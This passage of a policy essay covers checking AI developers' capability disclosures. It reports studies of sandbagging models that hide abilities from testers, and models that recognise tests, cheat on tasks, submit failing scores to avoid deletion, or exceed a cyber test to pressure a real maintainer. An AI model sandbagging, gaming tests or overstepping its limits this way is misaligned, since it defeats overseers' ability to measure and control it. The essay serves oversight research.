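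The office also needs people who can understand the files. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a staff of 15 could triage between 100 and 1,000 reports a year on an initial budget of about $8 million. If each person works 230 days a year, that allows about seven weeks of one person's time per report for 100 reports, or three and a half days for 1,000. In three and a half days, a reviewer could notice that a hacking test had used no tools, but probably couldn't judge a fine-tuning dataset.

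The number of files should be nearer the low end. O'Brien and colleagues expect most early reports to come from five to ten companies. If ten companies each filed on three types of risk for four models a year, there would be 120 files, with nearly 29 working days available for each. Hiring will probably be harder than funding the office, because the budget is small and the office would compete with AI companies for the same experts. The proposal recommends flexible pay and faster hiring. The estimate dates from 2024 and was not meant to cover detailed reviews of elicitation, which would require specialists in biology and cybersecurity.

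Staff who can read a developer's account of its methods may not be able to repeat the work. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its fine-tuning method for gpt-oss rather than run their own version, because few organizations besides the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such large experiments.

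## Checking a disclosure by testing the model again

Even a full account of a developer's methods may not tell a regulator whether a better method exists. An independent tester can run the model to look for one and to check whether the reported method produces the reported score. Neither check is conclusive, especially if the model withholds an ability or the developer gives the tester too little access.

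### How a re-test works

Suppose Heron's maker reports only that the model solved 14 of 100 hacking tasks with one line of instruction. The tester receives the same version of the model, the tasks and a description of the method, and starts by repeating the reported test. A somewhat different score wouldn't suggest a false report, because models don't answer the same way every time. If Heron had a 14 percent chance of solving each task, two runs of the same test would differ by less than 10 points about 95 percent of the time. If the company and the tester each averaged five runs, that margin would shrink to about 4 points.

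The tester then spends a fixed budget trying to beat the score. AISI paid an average of $10 for a long hacking run. At that price, ten tries at each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000. A budget of $60,000 would pay for testing three set-ups this way and leave $30,000 for staff and fine-tuning. The regulator should fix the budget before testing begins, because a failed search means little unless readers know how hard the tester tried.

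| Tester's result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 35 with the reported method | The report is wrong or omits something that affects the score | Whether the cause was a bug, a different model version or dishonesty |
| 14 with the reported method, 18 after the search | Little, since chance could explain 4 points | Whether a bigger budget or a better tester would find more |
| 14 with the reported method, 52 after the search | The company under-elicited a model that belongs above its threshold of 40 | Whether the company knew of the better method |

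A score of 52 would justify extra protections whatever the company knew, but it would not prove that the company had hidden anything. The tester might be more skilled or might have used a technique that came out after the company filed its report. Only the company's records can show what its staff had tried, but under a state-of-the-art standard the regulator would not need them.

Outsiders have sometimes beaten reported scores by wide margins. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives examples from two sets of hacking tests. On the first, Meta had reported success rates of 5 percent on buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, and 24 percent on more advanced memory attacks. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, raised these to 100 and 76 percent with straightforward changes to the agent. On the second, InterCode-CTF,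 another group raised the reported score from 40 to 92 percent after five weeks of elicitation. Petrov and Volkov chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how often a re-test would find such a large gap.

### Recovering an ability that a model withholds

A better scaffold may not help if the model is deliberately underperforming. Researchers have studied this with models trained to withhold an ability until they are given a password. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early results. In one experiment, training such models on a small set of good demonstrations recovered most of the withheld ability. Another group recovered hidden abilities by training models to stop refusing harmful requests.

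Taylor and colleagues made the problem harder with a contest between two teams, run mainly at AISI. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had trained the models. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, fewer than the average of two and a half expected from coin flips. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three.

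Prompting caused many of these mistakes. The blue team tried sixteen system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, expecting that only a model that was holding back would improve. Honest models improved too, sometimes by more than the ones holding back. The team's expectations also misled it. The red team had padded one weak but honest model to look larger, and the blue team found the model's ordinary errors suspicious.

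In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct solution to a task from the test in question. One underperforming model improved so much that the team identified it with confidence. The other withheld its ability only on hacking challenges, which require tools, and the team ran out of time to set up training for such tasks. In the end, it classified two of the five models correctly.

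Taylor and colleagues later trained the second model on one hacking solution, and its score rose by about 35 points, compared with only 13 from the password. The gain from training therefore doesn't measure how much a model was withholding, because training can also make it more capable. Two honest models each gained 10 points on one test. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100 percent after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

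A tester who raises Heron's score by training it on one solution can't conclude that the model was sandbagging. But the regulator may not need to know whether it was, since an attacker who could fine-tune the model would get the higher score either way. Taylor and colleagues found removing possible sandbagging easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers concentrate on removal. AISI's summary of the experiment, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

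The training has to resemble the test closely. Training on a different test recovered the abilities of the model that underperformed broadly, but not of the model that withheld only its hacking ability. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered nothing, unlike in the earlier studies. Testers therefore need at least one correct solution to train the model on, and they may not have one for open-ended research or a new type of attack.

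Real sandbagging may be harder to counter than these results suggest. Capabilities may be easier to elicit from a model trained to respond to a password than from one that underperforms to protect a goal of its own. The second kind of model might recognize the training, perform well during it and hold back elsewhere. The experiment also had only one blue team, and both underperforming models came from the same version of Meta's Llama.

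### Adding noise and looking inside

Noise injection can work without a correct solution. Tice and colleagues add random numbers to a model's weights and repeat the test with increasing amounts of noise. An honest model should generally get worse. If a model is withholding an ability, the noise may disrupt the withholding before it damages the ability. They measure the effect as

φ = *m* / *b*

where *b* is the original score and *m* is the best score with any amount of noise. A value of 1.5 means that noise raised the score by half.

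Models instructed to underperform improved significantly in all 17 pairings of model and test. Across the study, φ ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for underperforming ones. A simple classifier using only φ was about 96 percent accurate on models not used to train it.

Mistral Large underperformed in one experiment although nobody had instructed it to. It solved two-thirds of 30 school math problems, while two of its noisy versions solved all 30. This is unlikely to be luck. If each of 500 noisy versions had a two-thirds chance of solving each problem, the chance of any solving all 30 would be about 1 in 400.

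The models in Tice and colleagues' study were already old when they presented it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions and school math. Taylor and colleagues got weaker results when they added noise to their own two underperforming models after the contest. The average φ was 1.09 on tests where a model was withholding ability and 1.04 where it wasn't. At those averages, a score of 50 would rise to about 55 in the first case and 52 in the second, a difference a tester could easily mistake for chance.

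Testing with noise is also expensive on long tasks. Tice and colleagues used five random draws of noise at each of about 100 strengths, which made roughly 500 versions of each model. Running them all on Heron's 100 hacking tasks at $10 a run would cost $500,000. A tester could try fewer versions or shorter tasks, but would be more likely to miss something.

More recent work changes the model more selectively. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares how a model's attention heads work together when it answers honestly and when it holds back. Attention heads are the components that pass information between different parts of a text. Disabling the heads whose connections differ most between the two cases recovers more of the hidden ability and barely affects honest performance. It also improves existing elicitation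 methods, including ones that retrain the model. But the tester needs access to the model's internals.

Testers who see only a model's answers have borrowed an idea from forensic psychology. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right. Someone who gets only 10 right probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the test could miss their underperformance. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), looks for this position bias by shuffling the options. It cautions that a sophisticated enough model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one. Neither test would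 help with Heron's hacking tasks, which aren't multiple choice.

*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging means performing below an ability that the tester may not know the model has. Its experiments partly avoid this problem by using only questions that the same model answered correctly when nothing suggested a dangerous-capability test. In a re-test, the tester could similarly give Heron some security tasks as ordinary customer work, then present the ones it solved as part of a dangerous-capability test. If Heron failed many of them the second time, that would suggest sandbagging, although the tester would have to repeat the tasks to rule out chance.

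### How often models suspect a test

That comparison works only if the model doesn't also recognize the customer work as a test. O'Brien cites AISI's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The previous model had recognized a test in 72 percent of cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 80 percent. It mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. A tester who searched the transcripts for remarks about being tested would therefore have missed most cases.

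Anthropic has since looked for signs of this awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's behavioral audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of the test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36, 35 and 32 percent. All of these figures depend on another model's scoring of each transcript. They also concern the models' conduct rather than their capabilities, so they don't show that Mythos 5.2 sandbagged on 43 percent of capability tests. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

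A model can recognize a test and still do its best. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that some models could sandbag when prompted but that there was not yet evidence that any did so spontaneously. Whether such evidence exists depends on what counts as spontaneous, since O'Brien describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. A re-test report should therefore state how often the model seemed to recognize the test and whether it scored lower when it did.

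### What the tester needs from the developer

The developer largely decides whether a re-test can find anything. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outside testers' access into three levels. The last row of the table applies them to Heron.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, the model's reasoning, a helpful-only version, and the option of switching off safety filters | Adds fine-tuning on the tester's own data and control over how the model samples its answers | Adds full access to the model's internal activity and more flexible training |
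| Developer's own tests | Brief statements about the tests, including conflicting results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What a tester could do with Heron | Repeat the 14, add tools and tries, and reach 33 | Fine-tune the model and reach 52 | Also look inside the model for signs of a hidden ability |

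A tester with Level 1 access could not reproduce Heron's score of 52, even if its maker reported the score honestly and described the method in full, because the method includes fine-tuning, which requires Level 2 access. The most successful method in AISI's contest, fine-tuning on one correct solution, also requires Level 2. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 access clearly within companies' reach. A law that relies on re-testing should require Level 2 access whenever a low score is part of the case for releasing a model.

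Deeper access creates security risks for the developer. At Level 2, a tester might be able to work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to each word. Charnock and colleagues think companies can control most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through a restricted interface or on site. Testers could inject noise this way, since they need to change the weights but not read them. In January 2026, when they wrote, no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with full internal access.

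Time often limits testers more than access does. AISI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, far short of the European Code's 20 business days. In a week, a tester could repeat Heron's first test and try a standard scaffold, but would have little time to fine-tune the model, fix bugs and run everything again.

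During a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model, so the tester could repeat the best method on the final version. A developer could also deliberately supply a weaker version. This would be easier to detect if the tester had a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights to compare later with that of the released model.

When testing is voluntary, a company can also decline to give any access. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

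### Running the test safely

A test meant to bring out a dangerous ability may lead the model to use that ability outside the test. AISI ran Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge 43 times with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. In nine runs the model went beyond the challenge and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says that the incident caused no real-world harm and that it has since improved its security, isolation and monitoring.

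AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. That is sensible, but it makes some disclosures harder to check. If a developer's best score depended on web search, a tester working offline might get a lower score even though the developer's report was honest. Testers could give the model a stored copy of the relevant websites, or let it read pages but not send anything out. In either case, they should report how the model's internet access differed from that in the developer's test.

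### Who should do the testing

A tester whose income depends on the developer has a reason to test less thoroughly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also recommend standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urge research into payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A regulator could, for example, choose the tester and charge the developer a fee. Some of the proposal's contributors work at organizations that test models, including METR and Apollo, which could gain business from the proposal but would also be restricted by its rules.

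Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. This is essential for a re-test, because a tester limited to the developer's method could keep confirming Heron's 14. They would also have an audit's findings lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. For a re-test, that could happen when a much better scaffold appears.

Brundage and colleagues describe four assurance levels, which differ in how much an audit takes on trust. The first is the best of current practice. The second, with more access and less reliance on the company's statements, is a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues say that the third and fourth are not yet feasible. For now, a re-test is much better at exposing weak elicitation than deliberate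 deception.

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers could run re-tests if their rules required it. Government institutes could also run them, and they have fewer commercial conflicts of interest. But no single group of testers will think of everything, which is the main argument for inviting the public to test as well.

### Prizes for beating a reported score

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers pilot bounties for finding bias and safety problems, partly because more outside scrutiny would help confirm or refute developers' claims. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) extended the idea to rewards for finding capabilities that internal tests had not revealed.

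Petrov and Volkov tried something similar in March 2025, when they held a hacking competition with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. 403 teams registered, most of them human. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 challenges, and the best ranked 20th overall. Even the organizers underestimated one of their own agents. They chose the difficulty so that it would solve about half the challenges, but it solved 14.

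The results don't clearly show that a crowd was necessary. One team had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another had spent 17 hours, but both solved 19 of the 20 challenges. So did the organizers' other entry, Anthropic's standard coding tool with a prompt for hacking. The test was too easy to distinguish them. Careful elicitation mattered much more in a larger, harder competition later that month, where the 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and the coding tool solved only five. The coding tool did worse mainly because the organizers had not equipped it to work with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required.

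Prizes don't guarantee that the best people will take part. Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that build AI for hacking, expecting them to want the publicity. None accepted, though one startup they hadn't invited did enter. A bounty for Heron would probably have to pay much more than $7,500 to attract professionals who can sell the same skills to customers.

A contest also rewards luck. If 50 people enter methods that would each average 52 on Heron's 100 tasks, and every task is roughly a coin flip, the best of them would probably score about 63. Before paying anyone or reporting a gap, the organizer should therefore rerun the leading entries on tasks that no entrant has seen.

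The main risk is that the prize pays people to discover how to misuse the model. Entrants should submit their methods privately, and only vetted specialists should work on biology. An open bounty would also usually have to wait until release, when ordinary entrants would face the model's safeguards and might be unable to fine-tune it. It would therefore work best for finding improvements that should lead the developer to update its report.

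### Evaluators inside the company

None of these outside checks would reveal that Heron's maker had already obtained the 52, but someone with an employee's access might find that result in the test logs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation based on five principles, including testing and auditing as well as evaluators embedded in AI companies.

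Anthropic had already started doing this voluntarily. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions.

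An embedded evaluator could ask Heron's product team whether its scaffold would outperform the safety team's, then watch someone try it. The evaluator could also repeat the work more easily whenever the model changed. But people who spend months alongside a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, including assumptions about which methods aren't worth testing. So a separate outside tester would still be useful, even if the embedded evaluators had seen every log.

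An evaluator that is free to publish its conclusions may still be barred from publishing the evidence for them. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove, it said, confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If an embedded evaluator found Heron's score of 52, a similar agreement could let the company redact it from the public report, so the law should give the evaluator a right to send the score to the regulator.

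## Enforcing the duty with signed statements, records and penalties

An evaluator who sends Heron's score of 52 to the regulator has shown that the company's report of 14 was too low. To punish the company for concealment, the regulator must also prove that the company knew about the 52 when it reported. Lawmakers could make that easier to prove by requiring signed statements, records of every test and explanations of better scores, and by protecting staff who speak up. Whether these measures would deter a company depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it.

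### A statement signed by a named officer

An attestation is a signed statement by a responsible person that a fact is true, with a penalty if it is false. For elicitation, it might read:

> I asked every team that works on this model. We know of no method, other than those listed below, that would raise the reported score by five points or more, or take it past a safety threshold.

METR has tried something similar without the signature or the penalty. In November 2025, while testing the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI a "Developer Assurances checklist". OpenAI answered the most critical questions five days later. According to METR's summary, OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. It also said it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools "known to drastically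 improve performance". METR did not verify these answers and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

A statute would need tighter wording. If Heron had scored 38, a technique that added five points would take it past the threshold of 40, but few people would call that a drastic improvement. METR's summary attributes the answers to OpenAI as a whole, so no individual is responsible for them. Two days after answering, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing. METR based its report on results it collected after that warning. A signed statement should therefore identify the version of the model and lapse if the company changes it.

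The officer would also need evidence about which methods are stronger. METR estimated that the longest software tasks the model could complete half the time were less than an hour long with Codex, OpenAI's customer scaffold, and about 2 hours and 42 minutes long with METR's own scaffold. The comparison is rough because METR did not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, but an officer would probably have been right to leave Codex off the list. A regulator who assumed that the commercial product was better would have wrongly accused the company.

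METR's arrangement also depended on the company's cooperation. For a review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received updated answers to an earlier questionnaire, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, as it had in 2025. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block risk conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An assessor that needs to be invited back may also be less demanding. In its review of four developers, METR acknowledges omitting some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment.

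OpenAI has since agreed to terms that give it more reason to answer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces a pilot with four outside organizations, including Apollo Research. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI provides a "formal attestation" or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose this and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the pilot.

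Suppose an engineer at Heron's maker tells an assessor about the score of 52, and the company declines to confirm it. Under terms like Apollo's, the public would learn of the refusal but not the score. The refusal would justify checking the company's records, but it would not prove concealment, because the company might have an innocent reason, such as a fault in the run.

A company could undermine a signed statement by having an officer who knows little sign it, or by listing so many published techniques that the list is useless. To make this harder, the law could require the officer to question each team, keep its written reply, and estimate how much each listed method improves the model's performance. If an officer asks properly and receives a false answer, the person who gave it should be liable, not the officer. If ten team leaders each spent two hours on this procedure at $150 an hour,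 it would cost only $3,000.

Penalties for false statements can also encourage companies to say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk. Another commenter replies that the law also requires companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A mandatory attestation would similarly prevent companies from staying silent in their reports, though they might still say less in interviews and blog posts.

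### A record of every run

A signed statement only records what the officer claimed. If the company also had to log every evaluation run, an investigator could compare the reported score with the highest score in the log.

In an early proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggested that developers document the results of safety evaluations together with the underlying code and data. A logging duty should go further and cover every run on dangerous-capability tasks, whichever team starts it. Otherwise, Heron's maker could leave out the second team's work by calling it ordinary research.

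Published reports are a poor substitute for logs. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* chose three 2025 reports that were among the most detailed available, and found that none gave a well-developed list of elicitation conditions. Heron's log might contain these entries:

| Date | Set-up | Score | Note made at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | One line of instruction | 14 | Valid |
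| March 9 | Command line and ten tries | 33 | Valid |
| March 17 | Command line, ten tries and fine-tuning | 52 | Valid |
| March 19 | As on March 17, with web access | 71 | Rejected because the model found published solutions |

If the company reported only the 14 on April 2, an investigator could see within minutes that it had left out a valid score of 52. Omitting the 71 would not be evidence of concealment, because two weeks earlier the testers had recorded a good reason for rejecting it.

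Those notes are essential because raw scores can be misleading. In its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete half of tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure. The estimate rose to more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider either figure robust. If a company reported 11 hours and its log contained the 270-hour figure without explanation, a regulator could wrongly accuse it of hiding the higher result.

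Software alone can't sort valid runs from invalid ones. METR's automated monitor for cheating flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but staff confirmed cheating in only 14 of them. The log should therefore include the transcripts to let an investigator check whether the testers had good reasons for excluding a result.

The easiest way to evade the duty is to leave a run out of the log. Companies could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the log each day, which would reveal later changes but not a run that was never logged. It would be safer for the software that runs the model to log every run automatically, including abandoned ones. Investigators could also compare the log with records of chip use, but they could easily overlook a $10,000 test at a company that spends billions on computing. A determined team might also disguise the tasks or run them on an unmonitored system.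 The law could at least make an unlogged run a breach in itself, so that the regulator would not have to prove why it was missing.

Storing the logs would cost almost nothing. At about four bytes per token, a thousand runs of 50 million tokens each would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Securing them would cost more, even if they stayed on the company's own systems. Some researchers might also run fewer experiments if a stray high score could later be used against their employer, so logging works better alongside a required minimum search effort.

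### Making the developer explain a better score

Lawmakers could instead shift part of the burden of proof to the developer:

If an outside tester spends no more than $60,000 and beats a reported score by at least 15 points, the developer must explain the difference within 20 business days. If it can't, the regulator may presume that the developer knew of a stronger method.

Suppose a tester with adequate access gets Heron to score 52. The company could reply that the tester used a technique published after its report, that the model copied answers from the internet, or that fine-tuning had taught it new skills. It could also produce its log. If the log was complete and showed no score above 14, the company would rebut the presumption of knowledge, although the score of 52 would still require extra protections. If the log contained the entry from March 17, the regulator would have direct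 evidence of knowledge and would not need the presumption.

Without a log, an honest company would have to prove that nobody there knew of a better method, which is nearly impossible. Burden shifting is therefore fair only if the company has a practical way to keep reliable records. Combining burden shifting with logs would reverse one of the incentives under the best mode rule, because a company would benefit from writing down what it had tried.

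Someone must also judge whether an explanation is good enough. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a survey about model use as part of its case on the risks from AI automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, among other things, and thought the results gave little evidence about the overall risk. These objections don't show that Anthropic was wrong about the risk. But a regulator should also be free to reject a survey if Heron's maker answered a challenge with one in which its engineers said a score of 52 had surprised them.

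The margin has to be large enough that a tester is unlikely to reach it by luck. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and its developer reports a score of 50. A tester who repeats the same method has about a 3 percent chance of scoring 60 or more. If 20 testers try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 44 percent. If the margin is 15 points instead of 10, that chance falls to between 3 and 4 percent. The regulator could reduce the chance further by repeating the best method on new tasks before asking for an explanation.

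As with updates, a smaller gain should also count if it crosses a threshold and holds up in a repeat test with enough tasks. Otherwise a company could report a score of 30 without penalty when it knew of a 44.

Anyone with the right to challenge a score would also need enough access to the model to re-test it. Competitors might file weak challenges to waste a developer's time. The regulator could discourage this by requiring challengers to submit transcripts and to pay for a repeat test if it doesn't confirm their result.

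### Staff who have seen the higher score

The members of Heron's second team know about the 52 long before an outsider could find it. California already depends heavily on such insiders. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes a report commissioned by the state's governor, which uses the example of the tobacco industry to show that "companies can distort public understanding despite available evidence". A company that published the 14 and kept the 52 in its files would distort public understanding in a similar way.

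SB 53 protects certain employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Companies must also provide an anonymous channel. A protected engineer who thought that publishing only the 14 was misleading could tell the attorney general about the 52. But the list of people the engineer may report to doesn't include an outside evaluator, even one the company has invited in.

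In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI showed why staff need clear rules on talking to evaluators. The company had asked METR to investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Around the end of September, it dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation and Balesni had also worked on it, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

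OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three researchers, but it did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

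The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give more detail in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the company was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had removed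 sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company, and had kept his managers informed. The three deny leaking information to the press about models that would be harder to monitor.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. The letter is more specific than OpenAI's statements, but the people who wrote it have an obvious interest in the outcome, and OpenAI may have legitimate reasons not to publish details about former employees. Neither side alleges that anyone hid an evaluation result. Even so, an engineer who followed the dispute might decide not to tell an evaluator about a score like Heron's 52, whether or not OpenAI acted properly.

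Korbak and colleagues urge OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A law could set a minimum rule for every developer by letting staff give evaluation scores and methods to the regulator or an appointed evaluator, and by barring companies from punishing them for it. Ordinary confidentiality rules would still apply to everything else.

The letter also warns that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the November pilot appears much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the promise. No public evidence shows that the dismissals caused these restrictions, but evaluators with less access depend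 more on what staff are willing to tell them.

An employee might also accuse the company wrongly, out of resentment or after mistaking a faulty run for a valid one. The regulator could use a log to check the claim privately before acting. A company could limit what staff can report by restricting who sees the scores, but this would also make it harder for colleagues to spot mistakes. Running a reporting channel costs little compared with the other measures.

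### The expected cost of concealment

All four measures are meant to raise the chance that a company pays for hiding a result. Let *d* be the chance that the regulator discovers the higher score, *k* the chance that it can then prove the company knew, and *F* the penalty. The expected cost of concealment is

E = *d* × *k* × *F*

Suppose *d* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.2 without logs but 0.8 with them. These figures are invented, but they show how much records and penalties can matter:

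| Penalty | Expected cost without logs | Expected cost with logs |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million once | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| $1 million a day for 100 days | $6 million | $24 million |

If Heron's maker would gain $10 million by releasing the model earlier, the penalty for concealment would have to reach about $167 million to cancel out the gain without logs, but only $42 million with them. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so in either case the company would gain far more than it would pay unless the state could prove many violations. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would be large enough under these assumptions, but only if investigators had good records.

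The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If protected reporting raised the chance of discovery to 0.5, the expected cost with logs and daily penalties would rise to $40 million. If the company then kept the decisive run out of the log and *k* fell back to 0.2, the cost would drop to $10 million, the same as the gain. A company could also correct its report after 20 days, which would cut the maximum penalty to $20 million and the expected cost with logs to $4.8 million. Regulators want early corrections, but the company could profit from a short deception because this cost is less than the gain.

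The gain could be much larger than $10 million. A company with $5.2 billion in annual revenue takes in more than that every day. Penalties tied to revenue adjust for this. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum is €600 million. Even without logs, the expected cost of that penalty would be €36 million, if the Commission imposed the full amount.

Honest companies also face an expected cost from mistaken penalties. Suppose the regulator investigates 10 percent of honest companies and wrongly concludes in 2 percent of those investigations that the company knew of a better score. With a $100 million penalty, that would cost an honest company $200,000 on average. If a looser standard of proof raised the error rate to 10 percent, the average cost would rise to $1 million. Better records are preferable to a looser standard because they can help the regulator both catch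 guilty companies and clear innocent ones.

### Fines, corrections and delays

A government can ask a court to make a company change its conduct as well as pay a penalty. For example, in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. The state is seeking court orders as well as money, though the case concerns the control of dangerous tests, not elicitation.

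For an under-elicited score, a regulator could order a correction, impose a fine or delay a release:

| Sanction | What the regulator should have to show | Effect on a company that hid the 52 | Harm if the regulator is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | A valid higher score exists | It must publish the 52 and add protections, but keeps any profit from early release | Some damage to its reputation, which a retraction can partly repair |
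| Fine | The company knew of the score | It loses money, perhaps less than it gained | A court can order a refund |
| Delayed release | A higher score exists, for a pause until protections are ready; knowledge, for any extra delay | It loses some or all of its head start | Nobody can return the lost time |

A correction is the quickest remedy and the fairest one for an honest mistake, because the regulator doesn't have to investigate what anyone knew. But it is a weak deterrent by itself. If Heron's maker expected only an order to publish the score of 52 later, it could hide the score and keep whatever it earned in the meantime.

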